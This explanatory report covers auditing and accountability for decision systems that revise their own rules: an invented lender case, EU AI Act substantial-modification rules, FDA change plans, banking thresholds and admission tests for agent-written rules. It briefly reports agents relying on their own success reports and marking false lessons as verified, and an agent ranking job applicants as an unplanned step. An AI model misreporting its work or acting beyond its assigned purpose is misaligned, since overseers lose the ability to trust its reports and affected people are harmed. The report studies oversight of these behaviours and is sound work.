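# Auditing and accountability for decision systems that change their own rules

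## Systems that revise their own rules, and what is asked of them

An automated decision system is software that decides individual cases, or recommends decisions, by applying rules to data about each case. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, public agencies to check benefit claims, and online marketplaces to stop fraudulent payments. For a long time, people wrote the rules and the software applied them. Some current systems also help write the rules, either by retraining on new data or by using a language model to draft new rules while the system is in service.

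Auditing a system that revises its own rules means checking what it decided and which rules it used. Accountability means that some person or organisation has to answer for the result. Both are harder when the rule used in a case may be gone by the time anyone asks about it.

A decision rule can also become unlawful without being edited, because legislatures and courts change the law that applies to it. An operator can log every edit to its own software, but it has to monitor changes in the law separately.

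In this report, a decision rule is whatever determines the outcome of a case. A rule change is any addition, edit or removal of a decision rule once the system is in use, whoever or whatever makes it. A rule-set version is the complete set of decision rules in force during a stated period, under one identifier.

### Where a decision rule sits

One system can hold decision rules in several places. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a fraud detector they built at eBay for experiments. Its base includes 2,219 gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained in sequence so that each corrects errors left by the ones before it. The detector blends these with 500 trees of another kind and uses 500 features of each transaction. Training sets the branching points, so they are learned weights in the broad sense of numbers that no person chose.

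The trees produce a score between 0 and 1,000, and the system raises an alert when the score reaches a cut-off. The cut-off is also a decision rule. A manager who lowers it by a few points changes the outcome for many transactions without changing the model.

On top of the score the eBay team placed written rules. Three language models read a summary of the detector's trees and of the features to which it gives too little weight, and then propose conditions under which fraud might slip through. Each rule is a readable combination of conditions, for example that one feature lies above a certain value while another is missing. The team then measures the rule's lift: the fraud rate among transactions that match it, divided by the fraud rate among all transactions in the same score range. The correction works by addition:

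logit(p\*) = logit(p) + Σ log(liftₖ) · Rₖ

Here p is the transaction's original score as a percentile, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and Rₖ is 1 if rule k matches and 0 otherwise. A matching rule with a lift of 2 therefore doubles the odds. For example, a transaction at the 80th percentile, with odds of 4 to 1, moves to 8 to 1, or a p of about 0.89. The team averages the results of many such rule sets and converts the average back to the old scale, so the old cut-off still applies. Switching off the written rules restores the original score exactly.

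The effect of changing a rule depends partly on where the rule is in the system. When Qu and colleagues updated the learned trees on newer data, even a carefully tuned update of a single training round reduced the share of fraud caught by 7.69 percentage points at equal precision (the share of alerts that are correct). The written layer increased the share of fraud caught by 2.26 points. They attribute the difference to the training data, which came only from transactions that earlier filters had approved, so further training reinforced the same bias. These results come from past data, because eBay has not deployed the layer. On a public benchmark without that bias, the layer had almost no effect on the share of fraud caught, and one of the three language models, used alone, made the eBay detector slightly worse.

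Agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also store rules as plain text. Microsoft offers one that reviews an organisation's sign-in policies, such as who must confirm a login with a second factor. Administrators can give it custom instructions in ordinary English, for example that members of an emergency-access group are exempt from any policy requiring a second factor. The agent takes these instructions into account whenever it finds a gap in the policies, so editing them changes what it recommends.

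An instruction stored as a sentence is easy to read, but a language model still has to interpret it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study of four regulatory regimes, describes a generative model's precise response as unpredictable and irreproducible. It also adopts the term "runtime behavioural drift" for agents whose behaviour shifts through accumulated interaction. If the study is right, comparing yesterday's stored instructions with today's will miss some changes in the rule the agent in effect applies.

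### Who makes the change

The most familiar kind of rule change is an edit by a person, and people can still edit rules that a language model drafted. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes search patterns for sorting text or finding items in it. The system uses the language model only while it is learning. Afterwards the patterns run without the model, and anyone who can read them can see why a given piece of text matched.

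The researchers' main test had the patterns find eight types of personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers read the learned rules and found three faults. The rule for quantities, for example, kept matching case numbers such as 1432/03. They attached one sentence of feedback to each faulty rule, and the language model revised the set in 92 seconds. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision with the share of true items found, rose from 5.7 to 35.6 for quantities. It rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points for the other two types that received feedback. Of two types that received no feedback, dates stayed at 85.1 and demographic attributes fell from 40.4 to 37.7.

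Repeated runs of the system vary by about 3 points, so only the gain on quantities clearly exceeds the noise. The fall on demographic attributes may be chance, or it may reflect a familiar problem in rule maintenance, where a fix in one place breaks something elsewhere. One repair round is not enough to tell which. The human role in this edit was also small, since a person wrote the complaint and a language model wrote the new rule.

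In a different arrangement, the system proposes changes and a person approves them. Microsoft's sign-in agent runs every 24 hours, looks for users and applications that no policy covers, and suggests a new policy or a change to an existing one. It changes an existing policy only if an administrator explicitly approves. By default, it can create a new policy without approval, but only in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without enforcing it. Administrators can require approval for these policies too. In organisations that connect the agent to ServiceNow, a system for handling change requests, the agent can carry out a change by itself once someone has approved the request there. The rules for changing policies therefore depend on settings, and an auditor needs to know what those settings were on the day in question.

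RuleChef also adopts changes without needing a person's approval. When the language model proposes a patch, the software tests it on examples held back from learning and keeps it if F1 does not fall or if precision improves. In what Kovács and colleagues call observation mode, nobody supplies labelled examples either. RuleChef infers the task from another model's inputs and outputs, writes rules that imitate that model, and from then on passes matching queries to those rules.

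The test task was sorting customer questions to a bank by topic. After observing 10 answers, the system had 14 rules, which covered 20.5% of the test questions with a precision of 92.7%. After 50 answers, it had 40 rules, which covered 49.5% with a precision of 96.0%. These are good results for so little input, but a mistake in sorting messages only wastes some of a customer's time, and the results are not direct evidence about decisions such as refusing someone a loan. The observed model was also right 98% of the time on this task. If the observed model is often wrong, the system will base some of its rules on that model's mistakes.

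RuleChef's more autonomous setting includes a critic, a language model that reviews the rules and files comments through the same channel as a human reviewer. Unless the records mark who filed each comment, an auditor cannot tell from the channel alone whether a person asked for an edit.

### An invented lender

In this invented case, a lender uses an automated system to decide on personal loans. Under version 12 of the system's rules, a human reviews every applicant whose income fell in two of the last six months. The system proposes a rule that declines these applicants instead, and it takes effect on 10 March as version 13. On 2 April, version 14 restores the old rule.

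Ms A applies on 8 March. Her income fell in two of the previous six months. The system declines her on 12 March, and on 20 April she writes to ask why.

| Rule-set version | In force | Applicant whose income fell in two of the last six months | Ms A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | until 10 March | goes to a human reviewer | applies on 8 March |
| 13 | 10 March to 2 April | receives an automatic refusal | receives a refusal on 12 March |
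| 14 | from 2 April | goes to a human reviewer | asks why on 20 April |

Under version 13 the lender makes 4,000 decisions, 500 of them on seasonal workers, whose income drops every year when the season ends. The new rule declines 100 of these 500. Under version 12, a reviewer would have approved 65 of the 100, or 13% of all the seasonal workers who applied in those weeks. The other 35 would still have been refused, but later and by a person. A real lender would not know the figure of 65 unless someone went back through the 100 files, because version 12 left these cases to a reviewer's judgement and no reviewer saw them under version 13.

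The text of the new rule does not mention seasonal work. Ms A's refusal would read the same whether an employee approved version 13 or the system adopted it alone.

### Audit, explanation and account

A system is auditable if someone who had no part in running it can establish from its records what it decided and under which version of its rules. When the rule is fixed, an auditor can learn much by testing the live system, because the same rule decided last month's cases. This does not work at the lender. A test on 20 April runs version 14, which treats falling incomes as version 12 did, and finds nothing wrong. The 4,000 decisions made between those two versions came from a rule that the live system no longer contains.

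Records of changes help only if they contain the right names. Microsoft links the audit-log entries for its agent's actions to the user or agent identity that enabled the agent. An auditor would also need the approval record to find out which administrator accepted a particular suggestion.

A decision is explainable if someone can state, in terms the affected person can follow, which facts and which rule produced it. This is hard even when a system's rules stay the same. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview, a public introduction to the law, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which can make it hard to assess whether someone was treated unfairly, for example in hiring or in an application for public benefits. A language model asked to explain its reasoning will produce a plausible account, but Reed and colleagues warn that this account need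 not be true.

If the rules have changed since a decision, the lender also risks explaining the wrong one. An employee who runs Ms A's file through the system on 20 April will see a referral to a reviewer, which is correct under version 14 but doesn't explain why she was refused. Looking up the rules by her application date would also give the wrong version, because version 12 was in force when she applied. The employee needs version 13, which is simple to state if the lender kept it. If the change had been an update to learned weights, the employee would have to put thousands of numbers into words, even with a perfect copy of the old model. Ms A may also reasonably want to know why a fall in income that called for a second look on 8 March was enough for a refusal four days later, and no single version contains the answer.

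Accountability is the loosest of the three words. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people mean when they praise an official as accountable. The narrow sense is the useful one for decision systems because a regulator can check for the mechanism by asking who must explain what to whom.

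Several things that pass for accountability do not meet this definition. Publishing version 13 on the lender's website would have been transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it, because publication does not ensure that any particular forum scrutinises the material. Consulting seasonal workers before the change would have been participation, which might have prevented the harm but involves no judgement on conduct afterwards. Consequences need not be formal penalties. Bovens chose the word to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose sanctions but still obtain redress for people.

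The actor gives this kind of account after the fact, and a system that revises itself keeps changing between the conduct and the account. The forum then has to decide which conduct it is judging. At the lender, it could be the refusal of 12 March, the adoption of version 13 two days earlier, or an older decision to let the system propose rules. Different people may be responsible for each, and if the system adopted version 13 alone, nobody is directly responsible for that adoption. Some legal scholars call this difficulty an accountability gap.

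The actor may also know less than the forum expects. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. The company that trains a model knows its general failings but not how customers will use it, while the firm that uses it knows the setting but may never hear of the failings. They add that close monitoring gives a firm evidence of its own breaches, whereas a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. By that reasoning, a lender that stores every version of its rules also stores evidence that could be used against it, so it would be unwise to rely on firms to keep good records voluntarily.

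### Roles and dates under the EU AI Act

Much of what regulators in Europe can require of systems that revise their own rules comes from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machine-based systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

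The Act divides duties mainly between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Putting into service includes supply for the provider's own use, so a lender that builds and runs its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. A lender that buys the system is normally only the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, that lender can later take on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its assessed purpose. Reed and colleagues use the terms differently, reserving "deployer" for firms in the middle of the chain that adapt a model for others and calling the Act's deployer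 the "user".

The Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. These include the uses listed in Annex III and AI in products already covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission gives credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment takes place at one moment, so a system that revises its own rules differs from the assessed version after its first change.

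These duties do not apply yet. The whole Act was originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same dates.

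The delay occurred partly because providers lacked technical standards for how to comply. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. A lender that had prepared for the earlier timetable and changed none of its decision rules therefore still saw its legal position change twice in a few months, first through the amendment and then through the new standard.

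The high-risk duties already apply to the invented lender's system, but they will not yet apply to many real ones. Under the amended Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private lender with an old, static system could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties for years. If a lender's system edits its own rules, one of those edits might be significant enough to end the exemption without anyone having decided to end it.

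## Which changes need a new approval

Software needs constant maintenance, so a regulator cannot sensibly demand a new assessment after every rule change, but if it never demands one, it will end up supervising systems that nobody has assessed. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Older systems lose their exemption when their design changes significantly, which Recital 177 of the Act treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

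### The test in the AI Act

The definition is in Article 3(23), which the European Commission reproduces in its online copy of the Act. An operator can apply it as three questions:

1. Did the change come after the system went on the market or into service? Earlier changes are part of development.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification, although the system must still comply with the Act.
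3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it? Either is enough.

The requirements in the third question include risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Others will therefore judge the provider's later changes against a description that the provider wrote.

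Version 13 of the invented lender's rules raises both parts of the third question. Although the system still decides on personal loans, the new rule modified its assessed purpose if the lender's documentation described human review of applicants with falling incomes as a condition of use. The rule also removed the human reviewer from a whole class of cases, which bears on the human oversight requirement. Unless the lender had planned for such a change in its first assessment, version 13 was probably a substantial modification.

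The word "affected" in the definition could mean that the system no longer complies, or only that someone would have to check again whether it does. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports the second, wider reading, because the recital refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so a provider could still argue for the narrower reading. But that reading would oddly require reassessment only for systems that no longer comply, which are already unlawful and would be bound to fail.

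Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial change. According to *Article 43*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, this applies whether the modified system is meant for further distribution or the current deployer continues to use it. A lender that builds software only for its own use is therefore not exempt.

For most Annex III uses, nobody outside the company has to agree to a change, so "approval" may be a misleading word. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems through internal control if the systems fall under points 2 to 8 of the annex, which include hiring and credit scoring. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, in point 1, may need a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to carry out assessments. AI in regulated products follows the procedure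 in the relevant product law. A lender that substantially modifies its credit-scoring system must therefore repeat its own assessment and document the result, but does not have to wait for a regulator's consent.

### Roots in product law

The concept of substantial modification is older than the AI Act. In EU product law, a machine rebuilt after its sale can count as a new product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), connects the AI Act's test for substantial modification with the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 notice on applying EU product rules.

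Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as a new one if three conditions hold: its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and someone makes the product available or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

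Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer also need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects of a product that the modification did not affect. If regulators apply that principle to AI, a lender that changes one rule could reuse much of its earlier assessment. This weakens the complaint that every substantial modification forces a provider to repeat the whole assessment.

The "level of risk" is harder to carry over from machines to decisions about people. A new blade guard makes a saw safer for everyone who uses it, but a new decision rule can help most applicants and harm a few. Suppose an update reduces wrongful refusals from 200 to 160 in every 4,000 loan applications, but raises them from 25 to 90 among the 500 of those applications that come from seasonal workers. The overall risk has fallen by a fifth, while the risk to a seasonal worker has more than tripled. Schnurr proposes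 that official guidance treat a significant effect on bias as a sign that a change affects compliance, even if general performance improves. Without such guidance, a provider could cite the average as evidence that nothing had got worse.

### Systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that point, and describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain, calls for a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant.

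A provider cannot describe in advance every rule that a learning system will arrive at, but it can decide what kinds of change to allow, which data the system may learn from and how far performance may move. Schnurr reads the exemption as allowing learning to alter performance, provided the result stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. A statement that the provider will retrain the model every month would therefore probably not be enough, since it sets no limit on the outcome.

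The exemption fits some self-revising systems better than others. RuleChef, the rule-writing software described earlier, can adopt a patch whenever the results of its own tests are good enough, which looks like automatic adaptation. If a person had to approve each change to a high-risk system, as happens when Microsoft's sign-in agent proposes changes to existing policies, the provider might struggle to call the process learning. The provider could still rely on the general definition in Article 3(23), which excludes any change that it foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Read literally, this sets a looser condition for changes with human approval than for automatic ones, because the definition does not mention advance limits on performance.

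### A hiring tool, changed in several ways

Schnurr applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys a high-risk system to screen job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a set profile of skills. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. The system now serves a second purpose listed in the Act, and nobody has validated it on the new data. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in the first assessment, they are likely to count as a substantial modification.

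The paper then varies one element at a time and leaves the answers open. In one variant, the retailer adds no data or functions but uses the tool for all its vacancies. Schnurr regards a move from one listed use to another as presumably substantial, and an expansion within a single listed use as ambiguous. But under the Act, an intended purpose includes the specific context of use, and the vendor specified entry-level shop jobs. A tool that ranks cashiers well may rank accountants badly, so there is a good case for a new assessment.

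In another variant, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The purpose stays the same, so the need for a new approval depends on what the provider foresaw and on whether the shift affects compliance. Retraining made the eBay fraud detector worse, apparently because earlier filters had selected the training data. A hiring model that learns only from people it once shortlisted could have the same problem. A provider that wants to treat retraining as routine therefore needs performance results for each new version, even if the retraining was scheduled.

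The department might also change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor supplied. This changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data. The vendor evidently expected customers to use the controls, but it may not have expected every setting. If it tested cut-offs from 60 to 80, a retailer that chooses 65 is using the system as assessed, but one that chooses 40 is outside the tested range, even though the software accepts the number. The vendor could block untested cut-offs, but weights are harder to restrict because they interact. Ten weights with three possible settings each give 59,049 combinations, and a vendor that tested each weight separately would know little about most of them.

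In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose language model inside the tool with a newer one, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. The vendor could have foreseen that it would replace the model some day, but not how a model that did not yet exist would rank people. It could only have specified tests that any replacement had to pass. If it specified no such tests, the case for a new assessment is stronger for this change than for the other two technical ones, because so much of the system's behaviour comes from the language model.

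Providers often test a new version by sending some users to it and comparing the results, which can raise the same question. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. If the vendor sends every tenth application to an unassessed version of the hiring tool, those applicants receive real rankings from it. Schnurr points out that this could count as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Article 60 allows such tests of high-risk systems, subject to a testing plan, registration, supervision by an authority and the informed consent of the people involved.

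To make the test more predictable, Schnurr recommends sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the system around it, safeguards such as output filters, or the organisation. These categories cover decision rules that a software team might overlook. For example, revising a language model's standing instructions can be a change to the system, and changing how humans oversee it is an organisational change. The paper also recommends listing typical changes that do and do not qualify. EU officials have already published examples and a flowchart for medical device software. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also contains worked examples of software updates, although its thresholds concern only cybersecurity.

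The European Commission must produce guidelines on substantial modification, but its *Article 96* page gives no deadline. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, cover only which systems are high-risk. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming. In November, the Commission was seeking comments on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission appears not to have issued the guidelines on modification yet, so providers planning for December 2027 are working from the definition and from analogies.

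### Change plans for medical devices

US medical device law has a more developed way to handle changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before they go on sale, can approve a change plan together with the device. The plan describes how the system may change and how its maker will test each change. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans.

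The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts. A hypothetical device that checks brain scans for signs of stroke can illustrate them.

The description of modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change. For the stroke device, it might cover retraining on scans from two more types of scanner. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, so a promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague.

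The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, test its performance and deliver the update to users for each change. The stroke device's protocol might require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on scans not used for training, with separate results for each scanner. The manufacturer chooses these criteria before it knows how the new version will perform, which makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

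The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For example, retraining the device to support more scanners would let more hospitals use it, but could make it perform worse on the original scanners. The manufacturer also has to consider how one modification affects another.

Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new marketing submission for each. Other changes are subject to the ordinary rules on device modifications. The FDA therefore agrees to a procedure and its limits, and does not see each later version before it reaches patients.

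The guidance allows for changes that the software makes automatically. A manufacturer should state which changes will be automatic and which will involve a person, and whether an update will be the same everywhere or tailored to a particular site. Local adaptation makes supervision much harder. If the stroke device adapted itself at 50 hospitals, there could soon be 50 versions, and good results at one would be weak evidence about the others. A manufacturer with an approved plan can still release every update by hand, so the guidance's allowance for automatic changes doesn't show that devices in use make them.

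A change plan under the AI Act would look similar to one reviewed by the FDA, but the checks on it can be much weaker. FDA reviewers read the manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas an EU lender under internal control assesses the plan it wrote.

### Percentages in banking

Unlike the AI Act's test, EU banking law includes a numerical threshold for deciding which changes need approval. Some banks use their own models to estimate credit risk, and those estimates help determine how much capital the banks must hold against losses. A change that lowers the estimates lets a bank hold less capital, so supervisors want to examine large changes before they take effect.

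Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014 measures a change to a bank's model by its effect on risk-weighted exposure, which is roughly the total of the bank's lending with riskier loans counting for more. As adopted in 2014, the regulation requires a bank to get permission if a change reduces this total by 1.5% or more across the banking group, or by 15% or more for the loans that the model covers. If a change reduces the total for those loans by at least 5%, the bank must notify its supervisor before the change takes effect. The regulation also lists types of change that need permission whatever their size. A 2015 amendment added rules for models of market risk.

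A bank might have €20 billion of risk-weighted exposure, €1 billion of it under its model for personal loans. If a change to that model reduces the €1 billion to €840 million, the exposure falls by 16% for the model but only 0.8% for the whole bank. The bank still needs permission, because crossing either threshold is enough.

A bank can calculate numbers like these before it makes a change, but they protect the bank's capital, not loan applicants. Only reductions count, and a rule that wrongly turned away 65 seasonal workers might barely change the bank's risk-weighted exposure. A regulator who wanted a comparable threshold to protect applicants would need a different quantity, such as the change in each group's approval rate, and would have to decide which groups to measure.

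US supervisors relied more on judgement. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, set no percentage thresholds for changes. It called for banks to validate material changes to their models and left each bank to decide which changes were material. This lets banks consider harms that a capital figure misses, but two banks may treat the same change differently.

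### Small changes that add up

A limit on each change can fail to limit the combined effect of many changes. Suppose a lender's change plan permits a monthly update if it lowers the approval rate for seasonal workers by no more than 2 percentage points from the previous version. If twelve updates each lower the rate by 1 point, every update passes, but the rate is 12 points lower after a year.

If the plan compares each version with the one the lender originally assessed, the third update breaks the limit. This seems the better reading of Article 3(23), since the definition refers to what the provider foresaw in the initial assessment. But it also refers to "a change" in the singular, so a provider could argue that it has to consider each update separately.

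Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, but notes that this puts an extra burden on providers. Comparing the system with the assessed version at every update would often be less burdensome, provided that the operator has kept that version and a suitable set of test cases. It would also reveal the drift in the third month, whereas an annual review might not reveal it until the twelfth. A periodic review is still useful for effects that the regular tests do not measure.

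Other regimes deal with parts of the problem. The EU banking regulation forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. That prevents deliberate evasion, but it does not obviously cover twelve unrelated changes that happen to push in the same direction. The FDA's guidance comes closer, because under it the manufacturer's impact assessment should address the collective effect of all planned modifications. But this works only for changes the manufacturer could list at the start.

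### Systems that depend on each other

An assessment of one system can also miss what a change does to another. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it recommends doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and sets its alarm thresholds partly by A's risk class, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to limit false alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

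The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients. The update makes A more accurate for elderly people and falls within a change plan the vendor declared in advance. Taken alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification.

The consequences for the other systems could still be serious. Suppose A now classes an 80-year-old patient as low-risk whom it used to class as high-risk. System C then applies a looser threshold and raises the alarm later if the patient deteriorates, and D receives different information about who may need a bed. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but C's vendor chose its thresholds when "high-risk" covered a different set of patients, so C performs worse even though nobody has changed it.

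None of the four vendors has clearly made a substantial modification. System A changed as planned, and Systems B, C and D did not change in the ordinary sense. Arguably, the conditions of use for C have changed, since its vendor validated it with the old estimates, but it is hard to see how that vendor would find out. Schnurr notes that the Act says little about how companies along a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. Only the hospital can see the whole arrangement, so a practical change plan for System A would require its vendor to notify every customer that feeds System A's estimates into another system, and to give them time to test the combination before the update takes effect.

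The same dependence can exist inside one company. If the lender recalibrates a credit score, every written rule with a cut-off on that score may start to select different people. An auditor who compared only the text of the rules would find no change.

### Agents whose purpose emerges in use

The definition of a substantial modification depends on an earlier assessment of the system for a particular purpose. General-purpose systems outside the high-risk category have no such assessment. For these systems, the test is instead whether a change to the intended purpose makes the system high-risk. Under Article 25, whoever makes such a change takes on the duties of a provider.

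A company that turns a general-purpose chat system into a recruiting tool that filters applicants by their CVs has clearly given the system a high-risk purpose, even if the underlying model is exactly the same. It is less clear whether the purpose has changed if the company gives all its employees a general assistant, some HR staff begin to use it to summarise CVs, and a few then ask for systematic comparisons of candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. But a high threshold would miss cases where a manager always follows the assistant's comparison and so in effect lets it rank the candidates.

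Agents make this harder because they can choose intermediate steps. A company might instruct an agent to fill a vacancy quickly, and the agent might rank the applicants to do so, even though nobody deliberately deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases and asks the Commission to clarify who is responsible.

Until it does, companies can avoid some of the uncertainty by restricting what an agent may do. An agent without access to job applications cannot rank applicants, however it pursues its goal. If a company later grants that access, a person has made an identifiable change on a known date, which the company can assess in the usual way. Such restrictions give up some of the flexibility that makes general agents attractive. The company also has to anticipate which data and tools would lead to a high-risk use, which can be hard because even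 a folder of ordinary email may contain job applications.

### How much a plan should cover

A provider can reduce the number of later assessments by describing more changes in the first one. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, since it determines in advance how the work of reassessment falls on vendors and their customers. The paper favours a fairly permissive approach to updates. Developers change AI systems all the time, and under a strict rule they might avoid making improvements for fear of new obligations. CERRE's members include regulators as well as companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave the series support or input. These companies have an obvious interest in fewer assessments, but the argument still has force, because people would spend longer under a faulty rule if every repair needed a new assessment.

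At the invented lender, version 14 was a repair, and delaying it would have meant more wrongful refusals, but it only restored the old rule. A return to rules that the provider has already assessed should rarely count as an unforeseen change, and a plan can remove any doubt by listing it. The need for quick repairs is therefore a good reason to allow rollback without a new assessment, but a weaker reason to allow new rules without one.

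The argument for narrow plans is that a provider can test the changes they permit. If a plan permits any new rule that improves overall accuracy, nobody has assessed the rules that will result. The broad wording only makes unforeseen changes count as foreseen, and under internal control no outsider has to object to it. However, very narrow plans can be out of date within months and may tempt a provider to claim that a new change is already covered.

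A plan can avoid some of this conflict by allowing many changes while strictly limiting their effects. For the lender, it might look like this:

| Type of change | Covered by the plan | Needs a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Same kinds of data, with approval rates for each monitored group within 2 points of the assessed version | A new kind of data, or a larger shift in any monitored group |
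| Score cut-off | A value within the tested range | A value outside it |
| Written rule | Sends more applicants to a human reviewer | Refuses applicants whom a reviewer used to see |
| Rollback | Restores a version that the lender has assessed | Restores a version that it never assessed |

Under this plan, version 13 would have needed a new assessment because it replaced human review with automatic refusal, whether or not the lender knew that seasonal workers were at risk. A limit on approval rates would have helped those workers only if someone had thought to monitor them as a group.

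The third row works because an employee or a simple program can read a written rule and see whether it refuses people. Retrained weights contain no written rule to check, so if retraining had taught the model to give low scores to people with falling incomes, and they no longer reached a reviewer, the lender could have found out only by running applications through the new version and checking who was refused.

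## Testing a rule change before it takes effect

Written rules need testing as much as retrained models do, because even a clear rule can affect people its author never considered. An admission test is the check that a proposed rule change must pass before it becomes permanent.

Rules that language models write for themselves often do not help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable instructions ("skills") for AI agents, cites a benchmark in which skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success rates by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with no skills. Only one of the five configurations improved.

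An agent's own report of success is also weak evidence. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes a system that writes scripts for chip-design software and stores lessons from its attempts. When the researchers switched off the comparison with known correct results, the system relied on its own reports of success and marked at least one false lesson as verified in 12 of 24 tasks.

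### A gate outside the agent

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes its own rules and a separate program decides which ones stay. The Harness is software that surrounds an ordinary language-model agent. It changes only the written rules the agent can look up, not the model's weights, so people can read and remove every change.

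Each step of the agent's work first gets scores between 0 and 1 on measures such as task completion and coherence. A low score early in a long task may only mean that the agent has not finished, so the software tracks how the scores change over time. It flags a possible problem if ten steps bring no real gain while the best score is still below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below its best. If a more specific check then confirms the problem, for example by showing that the agent called the wrong tool, the software saves the session and posts a notice.

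The agent can read the notice, inspect what went wrong and write a rule. If it keeps deleting the wrong file, the rule might be to check a file's location before deleting it. The software then replays saved sessions with the new rule and decides whether to keep it. The agent has no tools for editing the scoring, the test, the saved sessions or the record of which rules passed.

### The admission test

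For each replayed case i and each measure j, let Δⱼ(i) be the score in the replay minus the score the software recorded when it saved the case. Let t be the target measure, the one that the rule is supposed to improve. The rule stays if it meets both conditions:

Δₜ(i) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed case i

Δⱼ(i) > −0.05 for every replayed case i and every measure j

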